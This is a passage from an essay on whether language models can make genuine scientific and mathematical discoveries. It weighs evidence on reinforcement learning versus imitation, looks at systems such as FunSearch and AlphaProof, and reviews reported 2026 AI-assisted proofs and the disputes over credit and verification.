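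Suppose a problem takes five steps and the model gets each right one time in ten. It solves the problem once in 100,000 attempts, so training on that problem alone would almost never produce a reward. But the model would often earn rewards on easier problems that need only one of the steps. If training on those raises its success rate on each step to nine times in ten, it will solve the five-step problem about 59 per cent of the time, without ever having earned a reward for it. The original model could already have produced the solution, but had only a 0.3 per cent chance of finding it in 256 attempts.

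This works only if the model can already sometimes perform each step of the missing solution, and if somebody has supplied suitable easier problems. If a proof needs one unfamiliar idea, the model has nothing to practise on. The argument therefore supports the claim that models can make discoveries by recombining known steps more than the claim that they can find the kind of new principles Zahavy and Javed have in mind.

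Another remedy is to show the model a few solutions. Cai and colleagues had each model imitate a teacher's solutions, ten to problems it could barely solve and ten to problems just beyond its reach. They then continued with reinforcement learning and repeated the process twice. Before this training, five models had failed on a total of 538 problems in 256 attempts at each. Afterward they solved 226 of those, but the final total of 350 failures implies that they also failed on 38 problems they had solved before.

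On average, this method raised the share of problems solved within 256 attempts by 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. But ordinary training produced large gains in some cases. It tripled one Qwen model's score on the 2025 AIME, from 12.2 to 36.7 per cent, and beat the new method there. So reinforcement learning doesn't always narrow the range of problems a model can solve. Still, the study fits a division of labour close to the one Sutton describes, in which imitation supplies candidate solutions and reward makes the model produce the good ones reliably.

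### Shrinking variety

Reinforcement learning can make a model's wording more varied but its final answers less varied. Wu and colleagues measured both by entropy, which is low when a model keeps making the same choice. For ProRL, average accuracy rose from 54.5 to 65.4 per cent. The entropy of its word choices rose from 0.44 to 0.52, but the entropy of its final answers fell from 1.30 to 0.66. That fall is roughly equivalent to spreading attempts evenly over two answers instead of nearly four.

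This concentration is mostly good for a problem with one right answer, because the user wants the right answer every time. It does more harm on an open problem, where the obvious approaches have usually failed already and 1,000 similar attempts may be little more useful than one.

Wu and colleagues also trained one base model in two ways on the same collection of problems. Supervised learning maintained or widened the range of problems the model could solve on all six tests, while reinforcement learning narrowed it on four. On Minerva, reinforcement learning scored 41 per cent with one attempt per problem, compared with 36 per cent for supervised learning. With 256 attempts, reinforcement learning scored 55 per cent and supervised learning 67 per cent.

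Raising the trained model's sampling temperature doesn't fully close its gap with the base model at large k. Yue and colleagues raised it until the trained model's choices were as varied as the base model's, and the base model still solved more problems. Training seems to have removed particular approaches as well as reducing general randomness.

### The dispute in 2026

Much of the newer evidence still suggests that reinforcement learning mostly makes existing solutions easier to obtain. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 school mathematics problems that a small model answered correctly only after training. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. Much of the early improvement came from formatting answers better, though longer training added a modest gain in reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training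 Example* (2025) had already reported that training on a single problem could bring a large improvement, even though one problem can contain little new mathematics.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) made the most detailed comparison in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*. They trained a Qwen3 base model with 4 billion weights and tested it on 120 AIME problems. They also built a hybrid that used the trained model's choice wherever the base and trained models preferred different next tokens, which happened at about 4 per cent of positions, and the base model's tokens everywhere else.

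| Attempts | Base model | Trained model | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.0% |
| 4 | 20.8% | 29.6% | 29.7% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 41.7% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% | 54.7% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 67.5% |

The trained model did about as well with one attempt as the base model did with four. With 256 attempts each, they did equally well, as Yue and colleagues would have predicted. But the hybrid did better than the trained model at 256 attempts, although its lead over the base model could be due to chance.

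The hybrid's success suggests that training taught the model some good decisions, and that a model can make them without losing as much variety as the trained model did. Over 16 attempts, the base model began in 15.6 different ways on average, the trained model in 3.2 and the hybrid in 9.7. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that the trained model had found lines of reasoning unavailable to the base model, because a limited number of attempts can't establish that.

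Their experiment also weakens the case that a base model's own probabilities can replace reinforcement learning. Power sampling nearly matched reinforcement learning on easier mathematics in Karan and Du's experiment, but here it gave no consistent gain on AIME problems. Simply imitating the trained model's habits could not replace the training either. The trained model had learned when to stop and check its work, and it often wrote "Wait" before doing so. When a rule forced the base model to write "Wait" at certain points, its accuracy fell from 10 to 4.5 per cent.

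Most of these experiments used models with no more than 32 billion weights. The leading companies use far more reinforcement learning on much larger models and don't release the base versions, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison on the systems most likely to discover something. The test problems also have known answers, which makes them a poor substitute for research.

A different kind of experiment starts with a problem whose best known solution can still be improved. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026), a language model kept learning while it worked on one such problem at a time. It made 512 attempts in each of 50 rounds, at a cost of about $500 per problem. The method set new records on almost every problem the team tried. It reduced the best known upper bound in a question posed by Paul Erdős from 0.380924 to 0.380876, and it made one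 graphics-chip program run in 1,161 microseconds, compared with 1,371 for the best human version.

Two features help the program avoid the problem of missing rewards. The checker scores each valid attempt instead of just passing or failing it, so the model can learn from attempts that are slightly better than others. The program also stores good solutions and starts new attempts from them. In addition, it gives extra weight to the best results, since setting one record matters more than a good average.

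These results show that reinforcement learning can be part of a process that finds something new. They don't show how much changing the weights contributed, because storing and reusing solutions can produce discoveries on its own. The method also requires a numerical score for partial progress, which many questions in mathematics and science don't have.

Loss of variety remains a problem even here. *CURIO* (2026) adds a reward for curiosity, based on how well a second model can predict the language model's next steps. On Erdős's problem and a problem about packing circles, its programs were more varied than the earlier method's at every stage shown. It also achieved better average results on five mathematical tasks than a matched version without the curiosity reward. So an evaluator that rewards only current success can discard approaches that would have succeeded later.

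### Variation inside the network

Sutton is also concerned that training gradually uses up the variety in a network's random starting weights. According to The Decoder, he thinks a network can eventually become too rigid to learn, which researchers call loss of plasticity. This differs from catastrophic forgetting, in which a network learns new things but loses old ones.

In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues showed that a neural network can lose its ability to learn as it is trained on one task after another. They made a long series of small tasks from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into categories. In each task, the network learned to tell a new pair of categories apart. The tasks did not get harder, so a network that could still learn should have done as well on late ones as on early ones. With ordinary training, accuracy fell from 89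 per cent on an early task to 77 per cent on the 2,000th, about the same as a linear network, which can't form its own features.

Their remedy, continual backpropagation, adds a small step to ordinary training. The program keeps a running score of how much each unit contributes to the rest of the network, based on how active the unit is and how strong its outgoing connections are. Every so often, it resets the lowest-scoring units, a tiny fraction of the total. A reset unit gets new random incoming weights, and its outgoing weights start at zero so that it doesn't disturb what the network already does. The program then waits a while before it can reset that unit again, so the unit has time to become useful. Networks trained this way kept learning over thousands of tasks.

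The method has variation, evaluation and retention, and it works within supervised learning. But the experiment tested whether a network could keep learning, and a network could do that forever without making a scientific discovery. People had already labelled every photograph, so the network learned nothing new to them.

Sutton and Javed think the two abilities will matter together in the long run. In the interview with Sequoia Capital, they defended the "big world hypothesis", that the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it, so an agent's knowledge is always a rough approximation that it has to keep adjusting to whatever part of the world it is dealing with. If they are right, a machine that spent years on one scientific problem would need to keep learning from its own results. The photograph experiment removes one obstacle to building such a machine, but doesn't test whether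 the machine would make discoveries.

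## The record of discoveries made with AI

Most of the experiments on imitation and reward used problems with known answers. Discoveries don't have that weakness, but they have no control group, and announcements rarely include how many attempts failed. Four questions make the discoveries easier to compare: what produced the candidates, what evaluated them, what the system kept, and what people supplied.

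### Three systems built around an evaluator

The bin-packing program that Duede and Friedman credit with a discovery was FunSearch, which Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *Nature* in December 2023. FunSearch also improved on a record in pure mathematics, the size of the largest known cap set in eight dimensions. A cap set is a collection of points, on a grid with three positions along each dimension, in which no three points lie on a line. In eight dimensions the grid has 3^8, or 6,561, points. The largest cap set previously found there had 496 points, and FunSearch found one with 512.

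A short program produced the 512 points, and the language model wrote only the rule that sets each point's priority. People wrote the rest of the program, which adds points one at a time in order of priority, and a second program to score the result. FunSearch then ran the same loop as for bin packing. Each prompt contained two rules with good scores, the weaker one first, and the language model wrote a rule to continue the series. The scoring program threw out any rule that crashed or broke the conditions, and counted the points that each remaining rule produced.

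The database kept several populations of rules separate so that one early success couldn't crowd out the rest. It periodically emptied the worse half of the populations and restarted each with a good rule from one of the remaining populations.

The model's weights never changed, so results were retained only in the database. The team used Codey, a Google model trained on code, but found that the choice of model mattered little as long as it had been trained on enough code. They also tried StarCoder, an open model trained only to predict the next piece of a program. FunSearch is therefore about as close as any real discovery comes to Sutton's division of labour, in which an imitator supplies the variation and something else judges it. People also chose the problem, wrote most of the program and defined the score. In a related search, they read the winning programs, noticed an unexpected symmetry,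 and got a better result by searching only for symmetric solutions.

AlphaProof, also from Google DeepMind, uses its evaluator, Lean, to guide the search as well as to certify the result. Its network takes the current state of a Lean proof, which lists what is known and what remains to be shown, and suggests next steps. Lean rejects any step that breaks the rules and otherwise returns the new state. A tree search like AlphaGo's then concentrates on the sequences of steps that the network predicts will lead to a proof soonest, and each finished proof becomes training data.

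Thomas Hubert and colleagues described AlphaProof in *Nature* in November 2025. To train it, they needed far more problems than existed in Lean, so they had a language model translate about a million problems from ordinary mathematical language into some 80 million formal statements. Many translations changed the meaning, but AlphaProof could still practice by trying to prove or disprove them. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, people translated the six problems into Lean by hand, and AlphaProof solved three, including one that only five contestants solved. For the hardest problems, it generated variants and trained on them for two or three days. This is a modest case of a machine setting itself questions, as Sutton wants his OaK agents to do.

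Alexander Novikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025. It applies FunSearch's loop to whole programs instead of one short rule. Google's Gemini models propose edits, automatic tests score the edited programs, and a database keeps the good ones. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method. The team also tried it on more than 50 open mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer on about 75 per cent and beat it on about 20 per cent.

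None of the three systems could begin until someone had written a scoring program or a formal statement of the problem. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve are also limited because a scoring program can show that one method beats another, but not that it is the best possible.

### From January to May 2026

In January 2026, Kevin Weil, who led OpenAI's science team, told MIT Technology Review that he didn't think the models were "there yet". Slashdot's *OpenAI's Science Chief Says LLMs Aren't Ready For Novel Discoveries* (2026) presented this as an admission that the models could not make novel discoveries. A reader pointed out in the comments that Weil had been talking about a "game-changing new discovery", not ordinary research. Weil's remark had lost this qualification, much as Sutton's claim lost its own a few months later. The Berkeley statistician Nikita Zhivotovskiy was more sceptical than Weil,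 telling the magazine that the models seemed mainly to combine existing results, sometimes incorrectly.

Weil's assessment was soon out of date. On 20 May, about ten days before Sutton posted his talk, OpenAI announced that a language model had disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can occur between points in a plane. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) calls the conjecture the first somewhat famous problem that a language model had resolved.

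Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced mathematical training, gave ChatGPT a 60-year-old Erdős conjecture and got a proof. According to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*, the proof used a method that no human had thought of, and experts believe it may have further uses. With so little training, Price is very unlikely to have supplied the key idea, though it took experts to recognize its value.

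### The Navier–Stokes solution

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had not known whether a flow that starts smoothly can "blow up", meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that it can. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the search in unusual detail:

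1. Staff gave different versions of the problem to separate groups of agents, which are copies of a model that can use tools and exchange messages. Some groups tried to prove that flows always stay smooth, and others tried to prove the opposite.
2. Nearly 100 agents solved an easier problem in about 50 hours. It concerned the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity (internal friction).
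3. Staff decided that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising target, moved agents to it from other problems and gave them the Euler solution.
4. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group and passed these on in new prompts.
5. About 88 hours after the start, a group of roughly 10,000 agents had a proof. A different model, GPT-6 Astra, took another 17 hours to translate it into Lean and check it.

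This process has variation, evaluation and retention, but Lean checked the proof only at the end, so it did not guide the search. The agents could run code and may have tested some ideas by calculation. They produced about 130 billion tokens on this problem, roughly the length of a million novels, so the staff can have read only a tiny part of the output. The agents themselves must therefore have done most of the judging during those 88 hours. This counts against any version of Sutton's argument that requires an evaluator outside the model.

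OpenAI's result doesn't count against Sutton's qualified claim, which concerns models trained only by supervised learning. OpenAI doesn't mention reinforcement learning in its account, but the model had almost certainly received a lot of it, as leading models typically had by then.

People supplied the problem, decided to concentrate on it, shared insights between groups, and provided a large budget. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). They also had outside information. OpenAI began on 1 September after hearing a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium Prize problems, famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. Most attempts on such problems fail, so a report that somebody has succeeded can justify an expensive search that would otherwise look hopeless.

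The rumour came from work by Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic. According to Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), they had worked on related problems for almost a year, with a lot of help from Claude and Codex, and had a breakthrough on 15 August. They had proved blow-up for the Euler equations when a smooth external force acts on the fluid. Scientific American reports that Buckmaster alleges OpenAI turned to external forces after learning of their progress.

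OpenAI replies that its agents received every version of the problem and that neither they nor its staff saw the pair's work before publication. It also says that its Euler proof, unlike the pair's, covers a fluid with no external force. But it cannot rule out that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products helped to train its models. Whether the pair's work reached the model matters for judging how far it worked alone, because even a hint as short as "add an external force" could save most of a search.

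Other people's published ideas also contributed. Buckmaster has said that he and Alpöge did not invent their approach, and neither did any language model. According to *Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026), he credits Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had studied blow-up under external forces for several years. OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet, so they probably had access to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers.

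OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof also uses a smooth external force, and mathematicians disagree about how much this diminishes the result. The official problem statement allows such a force, and Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) accepts that the proof resolves the problem. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* counters that the version without a force is more interesting and probably much harder. On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a solution to that version too, with a Lean library of about 600,000 lines, but they had not yet released the numerical part of the proof.

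### Yang–Mills theory and the wrong theorem

Quantum Yang–Mills theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists have used it for decades, but nobody had proved that it makes mathematical sense in four dimensions (three of space and one of time). On 26 October OpenAI announced that one of its models had proved that it does, which is half of another Millennium Prize problem. The other half, proving that the theory's particles cannot be arbitrarily light, remained open in late November.

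OpenAI had started to describe such manuscripts as "raw research data". It explains in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that it asked outside experts to organize the checking. For Yang–Mills theory, these were five physicists and mathematicians, chaired by the Nobel laureate David Gross. They kept the proof private while they checked it. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) report in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that the proof passed.

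Douglas and colleagues also warn in their report that Lean, an automatic evaluator, can check that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what people take it to mean. In early November, they compared the definitions in the Lean file with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and found that OpenAI's theorem was at first slightly too weak to show that the theory constructed was Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed.

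Lean accepts almost no invalid proofs, but it checks only the statement someone has typed in. If a theorem is badly worded, a system could prove it and receive its reward without answering the intended question. The committee checked whether the statement matched the intended question, which took about a month.

### Two results in computer science

Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that, on most random inputs, a quantum computer cannot answer a yes-or-no question about data with exponentially fewer reads than an ordinary computer needs. In early November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the conjecture. Its research system, running an unreleased Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (November 2026).

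Lean has also certified this proof. People understood it quickly, which was unusual for the results of that autumn. Aaronson wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (November 2026) that human experts had worked through it. He and Ambainis had posed the question years before, so the case does not help decide whether a machine can find good questions.

The second result concerns the speed of multiplying very large matrices, or grids of numbers, a basic operation in computing. For two n-by-n matrices, the school method takes about n^3 steps. Decades of work had brought the exponent down from 3 to about 2.37, and many researchers expected it to reach 2. Andreas Maier reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026) that OpenAI published a faster method in October and, on 24 November, an AI-generated proof that the exponent is exactly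 9/4, or 2.25.

By comparison, applying AlphaEvolve's 48-multiplication method repeatedly to smaller and smaller blocks of a large grid gives an exponent of log 48 / log 4, or about 2.79. AlphaEvolve had improved one small case that a computer could score, whereas the October result improved the general method, and outside researchers have since re-proved it. The November result includes a lower bound, a proof that no method can do better than 9/4, which scoring individual methods could not have established. So the model must have judged its progress in a way that could assess arguments as well as scores.

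### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859, Bernhard Riemann proposed that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on a single line. This would put the tightest possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value. The Riemann hypothesis was probably the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics.

Claude had attempted the Riemann hypothesis before. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that an employee had challenged an unreleased version of the model to take "a real stab" at it. Claude failed, but made unexpected progress on a related question. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6 per cent of the zeros lie on the line, and Claude built on their work to raise this to 67.2 per cent. The mathematician James Maynard saw no way to get from this result to the full hypothesis. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, was more struck by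 how the result had come about. He told TechSpot it was further evidence that AI can do interesting research, "as opposed to just solving specific problems that are fed into it". This bears on Thomas Wolf's objection, because nobody had given Claude the question it made progress on.

On 20 November Alpöge released a proof of the full hypothesis, which he had found with Claude. He published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean.

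Alpöge's note, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, is the best evidence of what he and Claude each contributed. Alpöge supplied the plan to combine two quite different ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and he steered Claude to the matching situation in the real problem. From there, he writes, Claude "far outpaced" him.

*A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier 2026) describes one of Claude's proposals as the decisive idea. The proposal draws on Stepanov's method, which proves a version of the Riemann hypothesis for a different kind of number system. That method relies on polynomials that equal zero many times over at the same point, a property called multiplicity, and ordinary whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. Claude proposed imitating multiplicity with a chain of "theta lifts",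 which transfer highly symmetric functions from one setting to another. If the proof considers primes up to X, the chain has about √X links.

Zahavy denies that language models can make the kind of guess that starts a new theory. Claude's proposal looks more like such a guess than a deduction, because nothing in Stepanov's method implies that a chain of theta lifts could stand in for multiplicity. But Claude was working within a framework that Alpöge had chosen, and Alpöge had already suggested that something should stand in for multiplicity. Another model may also have contributed, since Alpöge's timeline begins on 6 October with an OpenAI result related to Stepanov's method.

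Alpöge also judged that the plan was worth pursuing, which Claude might not have done on its own. Mowshowitz reproduces a forecast in which Claude gave such an attempt a 0.05 per cent chance of succeeding within 40 days. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* concludes that this proof, unlike other recent AI results, seems to have needed the expertise of its human guide.

The checking was thorough. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four conditions that the proof met:

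- Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which was part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem proved was exactly the one in Mathlib.
- Several separately written checkers accepted every step.

The first condition ruled out the problem that had come up with Yang–Mills theory, because neither Alpöge nor Claude had written the statement. Sutherland used Claude Code to run many of these checks, but they did not rely on Claude's opinion of the proof. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that one independent checker took under 28 minutes to check the whole proof.

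Alpöge describes the ideas first and the formalization as something that he and Claude also did, which suggests that Lean didn't supply the main ideas. But Lean probably caught many errors along the way. Alpöge admits that he has not yet mastered large parts of the argument, and a prose version ran to more than 250,000 pages. Nobody could have kept an argument of that size free of mistakes by reading it.

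### How new the mathematics was

An open problem can be solved with old ideas. Douglas and colleagues complained that OpenAI's Yang–Mills manuscript did not properly credit the earlier work its construction relies on. The complaint is partly about etiquette, but the missing credit also affects how original the proof looks, because a reader who doesn't know the earlier papers will attribute their ideas to the model.

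The recent records for elliptic curves are a clearer case of new results from an old method. The rank of an elliptic curve, which is a kind of cubic equation, measures how plentiful its solutions in fractions are. Noam Elkies found a curve of rank at least 28 in 2006, and the record did not reach 29 until 2024. Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised it to 32, but they used the technique Elkies had pioneered in 2006, according to another Quanta Magazine article, *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (November 2026). The curves are discoveries on the modest meaning of "novel", since they are new and anyone can verify them by computer, but they contain no new principle.

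OpenAI's release of 6 October gives a broader sample, with 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports that the company's model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so the number of failures is roughly public, which is unusual. If each group answers one problem, the model produced results on about one in eleven. About half of the manuscripts were unverified when they were released, so the true success rate is probably lower.

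*What the Machine Invented* (2026) sorts these results by whether the central technique was new. One result it classes as new concerns the ionization conjecture, which is about how many extra electrons an atom can hold. The proof uses hypothetical blurred measurements of the electrons' positions and shows that conditioning on the results adds little energy, however many electrons there are. Other proofs combined known techniques. One joined three existing constructions to show that a fluid pushed by a suitable force can carry out any computation.

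Yuen's reaction to one of OpenAI's proofs suggests that the boundary between recombination and discovery is hard to draw. The proof, which he discusses in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, starts where his own paper stopped. He thinks the tricks that take it further are probably known "in some collective fashion" to specialists in neighbouring fields. If so, the proof resembles the experiment by Abreu and colleagues in which a model answered questions by combining facts from two experts who each knew only half. But Yuen also describes a "leap of intuition" in the reasoning that OpenAI supplied with the proof, and he could not see why anyone would have thought to try it. Mathematicians win prizes for finding combinations that no other expert would have thought of, so such a combination is hard to dismiss as mere recombination.

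The mathematician Terence Tao set a demanding test in March, before any of this happened. Williams recalls him saying that mathematicians prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because they are confident that a proof would require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. The chain of theta lifts might be such a connection, but Williams thinks it is too early to tell because the proof is so long and rough.

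### Who discovered it, and does it count?

In June 2025 RAND published a commentary that predicted much of this argument. It pointed out that correct new results are easy to produce, for example by chaining well-known facts together, but that results that matter are hard to find. Judgments of what matters depend partly on taste and fashion, so experts were likely to disagree. It also predicted that after people had passed an idea back and forth with a model, nobody would be able to tell how much credit the model deserved.

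According to the commentary, the most convincing evidence would be a conceptual idea that people could understand once it was explained, and then build on, such as Darwin's theory of natural selection. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is certainly correct and answers an important question, but Maier notes that not even Alpöge can explain it from beginning to end. An expert told Quanta Magazine that his outline "reads like it was written by an insane person" and that only the Lean code made it worth taking seriously. The Aaronson–Ambainis proof does better by the commentary's standard because people have understood it.

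Some mathematicians think the whole point of mathematics is understanding. The day after OpenAI's October release, the Association for Human Mathematics denied that the release had advanced the field. AHM (2026) called the publication of over 700 files at once "a demonstration of power" rather than of scholarship. This is a serious view, but it doesn't support Sutton's claim. He requires that someone or something can tell which results are good, and a Lean proof meets that requirement whether or not anyone understands it.

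Authorship practices vary just as much. The Leiden Declaration, which thousands of mathematicians have signed since June 2026, says that credit and responsibility belong to people, not automated systems. OpenAI lists only itself as the author of its recent results, Anthropic has listed Claude, and Google DeepMind still names its researchers. David Holmes, who helped write the declaration, told Quanta Magazine that an author traditionally had the idea, wrote the text, answered questions about it and would be embarrassed by a mistake. A language model can do only some of these things.

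Fields medalist Tim Gowers raised a difficulty for the declaration. OpenAI's model had used some highly non-trivial human mathematics to disprove the conjecture about distances, but he thought no person should get credit for the solution itself. Human mathematicians also build on others' theorems without losing credit for their own.

Naming a company as the author also hides what its staff did, which makes the fourth question harder to answer. The Pioneer's *OpenAI’s maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026) reports that three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 Fields medallists signed a declaration warning that competition between AI companies could damage mathematics.

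*Construction of the 2D non-Abelian Yang-Mills-Higgs measure via stochastic quantisation* (November 2026), a paper on a simpler, two-dimensional relative of Yang–Mills theory, discloses in useful detail how AI was used. The researchers state that they had all the main ideas by February 2026 without AI. OpenAI's models then proved seven technical lemmas and propositions near the end, which the researchers list by number and checked one at a time. People produced and evaluated the important candidates while the models filled gaps, which is nearly the reverse of what Alpöge describes.

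### When a laboratory has to do the evaluating

Outside mathematics, testing an idea usually requires an experiment. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported using a robotic laboratory to run the experiments. They wanted a cheaper recipe for cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a test tube using machinery extracted from living cells. GPT-5 proposed mixtures of ingredients, software checked that the robots could make them, and the robots made them and measured how much protein each produced. GPT-5 then used the results to design the next batch.

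Over six rounds the laboratory tested more than 36,000 mixtures, and the best cut the cost of producing the protein by about 40 per cent. People chose the goal, prepared the materials and supervised the work. GPT-5 had received reinforcement learning, but it took the measurements to tell good recipes from bad ones. The companies tested only one protein in one system, so the recipe may not work as well for other proteins or in other systems. It is an improvement to a known process, much like the ride-hailing system on Sutton's list.

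Cell-free synthesis suits this approach because a robot can test hundreds of tiny mixtures at once, and each test takes hours. A drug trial or a study of ageing can take years, and a model cannot shorten that time by proposing more candidates.

A survey suggests that many scientists have already run into this limit. Codreanu and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech questioned 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for *AI in Science* (September 2026). Nearly half used AI every day, and on average they thought it saved them almost seven hours a week. About 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 per cent said it had shrunk.

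These are impressions, not measurements, and two of the three organizations belong to a company that sells AI. A longer backlog may also be a good sign if the new hypotheses are better than the old ones. But the researchers conclude that as AI makes some stages of research easier, later stages such as testing become the bottleneck. That is roughly what one would expect from the missing-evaluator argument in fields that have no automatic checker like Lean, where candidates are now easy to produce but still have to be tested in a laboratory.
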